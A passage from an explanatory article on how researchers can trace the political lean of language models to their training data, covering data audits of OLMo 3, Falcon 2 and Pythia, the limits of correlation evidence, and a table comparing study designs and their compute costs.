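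The audit by Ceron and colleagues covers OLMo 3's pretraining, SFT and preference data, and the pretraining data of two other models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the SFT and preference data. These figures help experimenters choose realistic proportions. Left-leaning documents more often discussed minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused more on taxes, Christianity and gun laws. Removing all the right-leaning documents would therefore also remove much of the text on those subjects.

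The average correlation of 0.88 between the documents' stances and the models' is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because with only eight policy issues the intervals are wide. For Falcon 2, the correlation is 0.88, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, it is 0.66 and not statistically significant.

The pretraining collections also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its main pretraining collection. If that collection correlates at 0.96 with the Pile, which Pythia trained on, then OLMo 3's correlation with the Pile must be at least:

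$$0.92 \times 0.96 - \sqrt{(1-0.92^2)(1-0.96^2)} \approx 0.77$$

OLMo 3 would thus appear to match a collection it was not trained on. One would therefore expect a high correlation between a model and its own data even if some other influence, common to all English web text and its writers, had shaped the model's stances. A stricter test is whether each model matches its own data better than it matches the other models' data, especially on foreign and economic policy, where the collections differ most. Three models are too few to answer this convincingly.

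Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a lean. If SFT doubled the strength of every stance in a model, r would stay the same. The correlation rose only from 0.91 between the base model and its last pretraining data to 0.96 between the SFT model and its data, although the SFT data are far more one-sided. This small rise doesn't show that SFT contributed little. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlations are associative and don't show what altering the data would do.

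### Choosing a design

The table compares five designs as ways of explaining the skew of a model already in use.

| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-versus-chat comparison | Net change in an actual model's answers across post-training | Both models answer the questions in a comparable way, and one descends from the other | Generating and scoring answers |
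| Data audit | Which opinions the data contain, and how often | Stances in the text become stances in the model | Classifying samples of documents; needs access to the data |
| Continued pretraining | Effect of text that a finished model trains on last | Late, concentrated text acts like the same text spread through pretraining | As little as one graphics processor with LoRA |
| Dataset swap in post-training | Effect of one SFT or preference dataset instead of another | The datasets differ only in the named feature, and the effect carries over to the developer's base model and procedure | Several fine-tuning runs per arm |
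| Retraining with a changed slice | Effect of the slice on the finished model, for one training recipe | The recipe resembles the developer's, and the replacement text adds no slant of its own | About 190 H100 hours per run for the 4chan models, and 20,000 for *Alignment Pretraining* |

Retraining the model gives the most direct answer, and if its data is public, a researcher could use the developer's own recipe. OLMo 3's main pretraining mix contains about 6 trillion tokens, roughly 11 times as many as each run in *Alignment Pretraining* used. At the efficiency of those runs, training the 7-billion-parameter model once would take about 220,000 H100 hours, and an experiment with two arms of five runs each would take about 2.2 million.

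A researcher could use less compute by starting from a saved checkpoint and repeating only the last stage of OLMo 3's pretraining, about 100 billion tokens, with the slice changed. By the same calculation, each run would take around 3,600 hours. This would measure the slice's effect in that stage alone, but the text would appear at a realistic proportion, and the researcher could apply the developer's published SFT and DPO data afterwards. Estimating what each stage contributed would still require a rule for handling interactions.

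Outsiders can't run any of these training experiments on a commercial model whose data is secret. They can make observational comparisons, which describe the model people use, including its full post-training and any hidden instructions. For instance, Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek-R1's Chinese-language answers were more favourable to China on 99% of their prompts. That comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from the effects of the developer's tuning or Chinese regulation. But it shows a large difference between two products, which an experiment on Llama 2 could not have shown.

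Observational work can also use real users' questions in their original languages. If the skew found in a training experiment doesn't appear in the model's answers to such questions, it may matter little to users, even if its cause is certain. More often, researchers find a clear skew in a commercial model, but only its developer has the data to trace the cause.
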